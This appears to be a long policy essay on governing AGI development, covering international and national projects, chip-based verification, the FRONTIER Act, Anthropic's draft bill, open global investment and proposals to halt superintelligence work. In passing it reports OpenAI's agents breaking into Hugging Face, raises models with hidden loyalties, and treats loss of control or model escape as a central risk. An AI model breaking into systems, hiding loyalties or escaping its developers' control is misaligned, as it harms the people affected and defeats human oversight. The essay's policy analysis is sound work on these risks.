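An AI that refused to serve any one country alone would be a better guarantee than a signed promise, and the treaty calls for such constraints. But allied experts would have to confirm that the model had no hidden loyalty and that a departing member could not remove the constraint by retraining it, and nobody can yet promise either. The allies would therefore do best to secure what they can before AGI exists, such as a share of the chips, kept on their own territory, and places for their own trained staff inside the project.

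### China's likely response

China could buy shares in MacAskill's project, receive profits and purchase advanced chips. In exchange, it would give up independent work on the most powerful models. It could never outvote the United States, which, if the treaty is read literally, could alone declare China out of good standing. China would have to trust its main rival to keep paying. It would have more reason to accept if the founders' consent were written into the treaty, or if it received some protection that the United States could not cancel.

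Belfield's plan leaves China out of the partnership. He expects China to criticise it as it criticises export controls, and thinks a rival that can't win has three options: accept American dominance, make a deal or threaten force. He argues that an allied project would frighten China less than a purely American one, because Washington could hardly persuade several governments and companies to prepare a surprise attack in secret. This is plausible for a military attack, but less reassuring if China mainly fears gradual economic harm, since American allies already take part in the restrictions on chips.

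China's diplomacy suggests that it prefers a broader arrangement. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, a forum for cooperation and governance open to other countries, with no plan to build AGI. China would probably refuse to join a club founded by the Five Eyes, continue its own development and court the countries that the club left out. If China also merged its developers, the international project would face the same race as a national one, though with more chips and partners.

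### The problem of verification

Each design that limits outside development needs a way to catch cheats. On Berg and Ho's assumptions about chip speed, the limits correspond to clusters of very different sizes:

| Limit on a training run | H100s needed for 100 days |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP, in MAGIC | About 145 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold Anthropic proposes for regulation | About 1,450 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP, in Intelsat for AGI | About 145,000 |

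Inspectors could find a site with 145,000 chips, but a limit that high would not have covered most of the Claude models released in 2026. MAGIC's limit would cover them, but enforcing it would require monitoring every group of 145 chips on Earth, or about 18 standard servers. MacAskill would let the project change its limit as algorithms improve, and Hausenloy and colleagues expected to lower theirs, but each reduction makes cheating easier to hide.

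Belfield proposes tracking individual chips. Each would have a number in a register, and whoever last held the chip would be responsible if it disappeared. Auditors could send a chip a coded question and time the reply. A signal takes at least 50 milliseconds to travel from Europe to China and back, so a chip that was supposed to be in Europe could not reply quickly enough from China.

If the world's computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, a register of newly sold chips would cover about 62 per cent of the total after one year and 85 per cent after two. But a few thousand of the older, unregistered chips would be enough for a forbidden run at the lower limits. Verification could probably rule out a secret project that outspent the official one, but it could not rule out a small one with very good algorithms. It would be weakest in countries that refused inspectors.

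### What Europe has started

European politicians use "CERN for AI" to mean several different things. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised a research council that would pool Europe's resources as CERN does. AIwire (2025) reports that by April 2025 the Commission was citing CERN as the inspiration for its gigafactories, although these are computing centres for many separate users. *The European Commission is playing with words*, a commentary in Science|Business, argues that such initiatives fall far short of what Europe needs.

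Shared science facilities give many researchers access to machines they could not afford. In *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, the mathematician Dimitris Koukoulopoulos (2026) wants the EU and Canada to build one. Academics would get free basic use of publicly funded frontier AI and could apply for more computing time. He worries that private companies might reuse researchers' unpublished ideas, and that they keep their strongest models for themselves. His facility would need very capable models, but it would exist to serve scientists, and private companies could continue their own work.

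Another European effort comes closer to frontier development. In February 2026 the EU opened a competition to train one large model. The prize is up to 2.5 per cent of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for a year, according to EuroHPC JU (2026), which runs the supercomputers. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation* reports that a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn won. The consortium plans an open-source model with more than 400 billion parameters that works in all 24 official EU languages.

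The newest joint effort is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which seven countries launched in Paris on 2 December 2026. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes a non-profit laboratory with public computing time and €800 million in private pledges over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports more than €1 billion in initial funding and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. The initiative aims to reduce dependence on American and Chinese suppliers. Neither report mentions a goal of building AGI, limits on outside developers or joint control of a dangerous model.

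EFAI's budget is tiny compared with those of the big American companies, but its computing time may matter more. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written summary, reports 100 million hours of chip time a year. If that is right and the chips are as fast as H100s, a 10²⁶ FLOP training run would use about a third of the annual allowance. The seven European countries could then attempt a model with as much compute as most of the 2026 Claude models, provided they could match Anthropic's methods.

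Success would make the threat of an "Airbus for AGI" more believable and give Europeans something to bargain with if Washington proposed a joint project. But EFAI is supposed to do open research, so other countries could use whatever it published. Europe would have to keep its best results secret before it could trade them for a share of control.

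## What are the alternatives to a state-run project?

A government that wants AGI to be safe could leave the work to private companies and regulate them, instead of building AGI itself, alone or with allies. It could encourage people and governments all over the world to buy shares in those companies, or it could agree with other countries to stop developing AGI.

### The case for leaving AI to the market

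A week after Senator Sanders proposed public ownership of half of the leading AI companies, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, published Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalisation, in which the state owns the companies, and "soft" versions such as equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships.

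Thierer sees a market as a process of discovery. Companies try different ideas, customers choose among them, and nobody has to know in advance which will work. If the state became a part-owner, officials would have to decide which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop. Japan's Fifth Generation project shows how that can go wrong. Thierer also thinks state control would threaten free speech and national competitiveness. He would deal with AI's risks through broad taxes and generally applicable rules.

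The argument works well for ordinary products. A company that sells a bad chatbot loses customers, and its competitors learn from the mistake. But this kind of discovery depends on surviving the failures, and customers can't tell beforehand which company's next model will escape its developers' control.

Liability law makes companies pay for the harm they cause, which gives them a reason to prevent it, but they can't pay more than they own. Suppose a company worth $850 billion, OpenAI's valuation in June, takes a 1 per cent risk of doing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the shareholders can lose only the company, so their expected loss is $8.5 billion and they have no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk. Courts can also act before harm occurs. Lau and colleagues report that Florida wants to bar OpenAI from developing new models without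 independent safeguards.

Licensing deals with the risk earlier. A developer that needs a licence has to show that its model is acceptably safe, whereas under most other rules the government has to show that the model is dangerous. This matters most when the tests are inconclusive, since the developer could carry on under those other rules but would have to stop if it needed a licence.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025 comes closest to licensing. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers could not release a model, even as open source, unless they took part in the bill's testing programme. However, taking part in tests is easier than proving that a model is safe.

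### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill before Congress would license the evaluators instead of the developers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of developer, each with the duties of the tiers above it in this table as well as its own:

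| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model's abilities and risks; report serious incidents |
| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for an independent audit every year |
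| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development | Retain a licensed evaluator, who can see unredacted records at any time |

An evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model's development, internal use or release. The power to suspend internal use answers the objection that a veto over release would come too late.

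The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also give evaluators a reason to be strict. An evaluator would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it could show that it had found the fault and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer had failed to carry out.

### Where the bill falls short

Evaluators would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is almost impossible when the risk is tiny and the harm enormous. Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $200 billion and each of 340 million American lives is worth $10 million. Extinction would then cost $3.4 quadrillion in American lives alone. The model would fail if the chance of extinction were 0.01 per cent (an expected cost of $340 billion) but pass if it were 0.001 per cent ($34 billion), and no evaluator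 can tell those two probabilities apart.

The compute threshold is the same as in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and would also exclude most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Officials could raise the threshold but not lower it, so only Congress could extend the law to those models.

Each emergency order would be short and would cover one developer's model. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, though the secretary could renew a final order by finding danger again. An eight-month pause would take a provisional order, a final order and two renewals. To slow the whole industry, the secretary would have to make a separate finding for each model, and could do so only once a catastrophe was "present or impending". Aschenbrenner's argument about leads calls for an authority that could make every developer slow down together before the danger was imminent, and the bill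 doesn't create one. Its sponsors may not want to. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Trahan promised to protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive".

A developer that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $10 million a day for each violation. Alphabet plans capital spending of about $560 million a day in 2026, so prosecution for wilful violations would probably worry its executives more than the fines.

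The bill would also stop states from adding requirements that developers disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents. This is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, which passed in 2025. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out that law will affect AI governance across the country and abroad. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to overriding state laws and adds that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

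A national project could escape the bill almost completely, because the definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity by the federal government.

### What are its chances?

By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the FRONTIER Act after it was introduced and referred to two committees on the same day. One of the act's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, had wanted a committee to take it up in September and add rules on containing models during tests (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). A separate House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

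Any bill that this Congress doesn't pass will lapse in January, when Democrats are due to take control of both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. But President Trump could veto any new bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has been circulating its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. The bill's definition of a catastrophe is similar to the FRONTIER Act's. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack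 or the model's escape from its developer's control.

Enforcement would be much weaker. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of not issuing one.

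One reason to involve a court is that an official with the power to halt a dangerous model could also use it against a company that has displeased the president. In the preceding year, the president had ordered federal agencies to drop Anthropic's products, and the Commerce Department had restricted two of its models. But judges may be too slow, since even the urgent steel case of 1952 took nearly two months. The FRONTIER Act compromises by letting the secretary act first and defend the order afterwards, at a hearing and then in court.

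Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and automated AI research. After safety advocates attacked the draft, Anthropic said it would revise the section on state laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). On 7 December the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had not read the text and that his team had gone further than it was supposed to (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*).

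### Which dangers can rules reach?

Ordinary regulation could address most of the failures behind the Hugging Face break-in. It could also protect model weights, as long as intelligence agencies help defend them against the most capable states.

American rules can't make a Chinese developer slow down, so a regulator faces some of the same pressure as the head of a national project. Rules also work badly if events move too fast. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write its main regulations and companies up to a year to publish their frameworks. If Congress passed it in the spring of 2027, the first frameworks might not appear until the spring of 2028, after the date by which some forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher.

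Rules also let a successful company keep whatever it builds. A regulator can inspect a company that owns a superintelligence, but it may not be able to make the company obey an order. That danger calls for limits on what any company may build, or for wider control over the company itself.

### Open global investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom prefers wider control. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that private companies develop AGI under an arrangement with five elements:

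1. People, funds and governments around the world can buy shares.
2. Legal and practical safeguards make it hard for any government to seize the company.
3. The company has stronger internal governance than an ordinary large corporation, for instance a board that meets more often and has its own resources for oversight.
4. The host government sets rules for responsible AI development, or works with the company as a partner.
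5. Countries add international agreements as far as these are useful and politically possible.

Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one such company or several, though he notes that a single company would find it easier to pause. He thinks the present industry already resembles his model, so his proposal is largely an argument against nationalising it. Anthropic has since moved closer to the model by filing to sell its shares on the stock market.

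Bostrom expects shareholding to reduce conflict because rivals would profit from the company's success. A Chinese investment fund, or a wealthy Chinese official, could own part of an American developer and vote at its meetings. Bostrom suggests a limit of perhaps 20 per cent for any one country. Less enmity makes a race safer in the model he published with Armstrong and Shulman, but shares alone would probably not reduce enmity much. Bostrom says shareholding would not make America's rivals give up their own projects, though it might make those projects smaller or less urgent.

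### Who would own it, and who would decide?

Bostrom argues that open investment would be fairer to the world than an American national project, which would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's people. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates that the coefficient for worldwide share ownership is 0.90 to 0.92. If every American had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, it would be about 0.96.

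Both figures indicate extreme inequality, and the comparison leaves out how votes are allocated. Americans would have one vote each in a national project, at least on paper, while shareholders vote according to their wealth. The richest 1 per cent of people own almost half of the world's wealth, and three asset managers cast about a quarter of the votes in the biggest American companies. Bostrom replies that investors delegate their votes to fund managers much as citizens delegate power to politicians.

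A company can also separate the right to profits from the right to vote. Bostrom gives an example with three classes of share, which carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes but the same right to profits. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, while the 1,000-vote shares would go to founders and other key parties. If a company issued 990 million one-vote shares and 10 million 1,000-vote shares, holders of the 1,000-vote shares would get 1 per cent of the profits and 91 per cent of the votes. Foreign investors might then share in the wealth from AGI with little say over whether to train the next model. Bostrom would like votes to be widely spread too, but the founders of a successful company have little reason to give them up.

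### Could the host state still seize the company?

Bostrom's safeguards against seizure include public promises from American leaders, treaties, overseas holding companies and data centres in several countries. The strongest is a kill switch shared among foreign governments. Each government would regularly send the American data centres a signed message, and the data centres would shut down if too few arrived. With nine governments and a minimum of four messages, at least six governments would have to withhold their messages to cause a shutdown.

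Influential shareholders would be a political safeguard, because American senators, pension funds and business leaders who owned part of the company would lose money if the president seized it. But the United States would still control the company's headquarters and most of its staff. A president who expected superintelligence within months might well value it more than good relations with investors.

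The safeguards could also reduce safety. Storing copies of the weights in several countries gives thieves more places to steal them from. Investors may also regard a long pause in training as a form of seizure. After Germany decided to close its nuclear power stations, the Swedish state company Vattenfall took the country to international arbitration, and in 2021 Germany agreed to pay it about €1.4 billion. A government that had promised by treaty to protect AI investors might face much larger claims if it halted training.

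Investors might also press for speed. A pause delays profits, and a board that can't explain it to shareholders may be replaced. Bostrom suggests making the company a public benefit corporation, whose directors can legally put a public mission ahead of profit. This would allow them to pause but not require it. Wide ownership also means that more people lose money when governments regulate AI. If half the world's pension funds depended on one AI company, few governments would want to stop it. Smith reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after November's midterm elections, and connects the fall with the new Congress.

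### How does open investment compare with a project?

Open investment would be much quicker to set up than any government project, since company law and stock exchanges already exist and investors would provide the money. Bostrom also thinks an international laboratory would struggle to keep secrets, because its staff would come from many countries.

Bostrom argues that a private company and a government can restrain each other, whereas a national project would unite their powers. This is a real advantage, but it shrinks if AI begins to improve very quickly. Bostrom compares that situation to a military campaign, which commanders can't run by issuing regulations. He accepts that the government might then need its own people inside the company, an oversight board or a full partnership. The arrangement would then look much like the national project that Aschenbrenner expects, except that foreigners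 would own some of the shares.

Other countries would have a reason to prefer an Intelsat for AGI, because a treaty could exempt the members' shares from American tax. By default, most of the tax on an American company's profits goes to the United States. None of these arrangements would by itself prevent a rival from starting its own project.

### Four futures for AI

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think that neither companies nor governments should be building superintelligence yet. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they compare four scenarios:

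- **Off switch and halt.** Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work, and later use them to stop it everywhere until they have good reason to think that it can continue safely.
- **US national project.** The American government races to build advanced AI and then controls its development throughout the world.
- **Light touch.** Companies continue much as they do now, with little government intervention.
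- **Threat of sabotage.** Countries hold one another back by threatening to damage any project that gets too far ahead.

They rate each scenario on four dangers. By "lock-in" they mean that harmful values or conditions become permanent, for example under a worldwide dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
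| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The halt is the only option with no "high" ratings. A national project would have to keep its lead, avoid a war, solve alignment and resist a power grab, and Barnett and Scher think at least some of these would be too hard. They expect light-touch government to lead to the release of powerful open models that help people make biological weapons, which are easier to use than to defend against. They also doubt this approach could last, because governments will intervene once AI matters enough to their armies and economies. They are not sure a stand-off based on sabotage would stay stable.

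These judgements depend heavily on Barnett and Scher's belief that building superintelligence soon would by default lead to loss of control, and that this would probably mean extinction. Someone who puts the risk below 10 per cent, as Hadshar and her co-authors do, could accept the rest of the analysis and still prefer regulated companies, especially since Barnett and Scher concede that a halt would delay AI's benefits, be difficult to arrange and not be a complete strategy. They also seem to be rating a halt that works. A halt that collapsed after five years, with several countries secretly preparing to restart, would carry a much higher risk of war.

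### The calls for a ban in 2026

Calls for prohibition became more common in 2026. In September, Miotti, who had earlier helped write the MAGIC proposal, urged governments to prohibit superintelligent AI now instead of waiting for another warning shot (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026). Sanders and Casar's bill would impose such a ban in the United States.

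Some of the companies have also moved in this direction, but not nearly as far. Lau and colleagues report that news of an Anthropic researcher's resignation over existential risk spread widely online in September. Amodei then published an essay asking the industry to slow down, and both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to do so. Trump had called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" earlier that month. The companies can withdraw their promises at any time, and their Chinese competitors made none.

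### Could anyone enforce a halt?

Enforcing a halt would require tracking almost every advanced chip. A 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 14,500 H100s, less than 0.04 per cent of the nearly 40 million H100 equivalents the world may have early in 2027. If inspectors lost track of 1 per cent of that total, the missing 400,000 would be enough for 27 such runs at once.

Better algorithms would make a halt easier to evade every year. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates, a model that needs 14,500 chips today would need about 400 chips in two years and only 2 in five years. Progress would presumably slow if researchers had fewer chips for experiments. But even if efficiency only doubled each year, 14 chips would be enough after a decade, and Barnett and Scher think making AI safe might take several decades. These figures assume that methods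 developed on large computers work equally well on small ones, which may not be true. Still, a long halt would have to restrict research on algorithms as well as chips. Policing that research would be far more intrusive, because the evidence may be a few pages of code.

Barnett and Scher treat these as open problems. They list about 400 research questions, including how governments could protect algorithmic secrets and what they could control besides compute. Their immediate proposal, which is easier to accept than a halt, is for governments to build the off switch first so that countries can stop if they later decide to.

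Supporters of a halt can also reply that enforcement doesn't have to be perfect. A secret group with a few thousand chips would progress more slowly than today's industry, and defectors could expose it. A halt that only doubled the time before superintelligence would allow more safety research than any lead in a race between national projects is likely to. But a halt would be dangerous if honest countries stopped and the least careful one carried on.

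### A halt would be a mobilisation too

Even the off switch would take a large state effort. Governments would have to register chips, inspect data centres, run intelligence operations against secret projects and be ready to shut sites down at short notice. Existing models would need better protection than they have now, because a thief could continue developing them while everyone else had stopped. That would probably mean building the secure data centres that Nevo proposed. Governments would also need to pay for the alignment research that might eventually let them lift the halt.

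A halt could have even larger financial consequences. If it destroyed much of the income that the big cloud companies need to pay their debts, governments might have to rescue lenders or buy data centres that nobody was allowed to use for their original purpose.

A halt would therefore use all four things a government can mobilise: money, infrastructure, security and command. It would also need safeguards against abuse. Officials with the power to search any data centre could use that power against political opponents, and whoever decides when a halt ends could exempt their own government. This may be why Barnett and Scher rate the danger of lock-in as medium even in their preferred scenario.

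The table below compares these three alternatives with a national and an international project. It assumes that all five would be carried out competently, which is optimistic.

| Option | Race dynamics | Security | Power concentration | Speed of set-up | Ability to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private development under public rules | Rules can slow domestic companies, but not foreign ones | Good if the state sets standards and helps; several targets | Lowest while several companies compete | Months for emergency powers; a year or more for audits | Good for one dangerous model; weak for a long pause across the industry |
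| Open global investment | Slightly calmer if rivals buy shares | Weaker if the company spreads its weights abroad | Wide ownership, but votes may stay with a few | Fastest; mostly uses existing law | The host state can order a pause, but investors will resist |
| International halt | Ends the race while it holds; a collapse could restart it | Existing weights and algorithms still need guarding | Low among developers; inspectors gain a lot of power | Slowest; needs a treaty and worldwide monitoring | Strongest, if countries can detect cheating |
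| National project | Ends the domestic race; may intensify the foreign one | Potentially the best, but one conspicuous target | Highest | Months to years, depending on emergency powers | One order is enough, but leaders may not want to give it |
| International project | Calmer among members; outsiders may still race | More people and sites to protect | Lower than in a national project if members have real vetoes | Two years or more, going by Intelsat | Depends on the voting rules and on who holds the chips |
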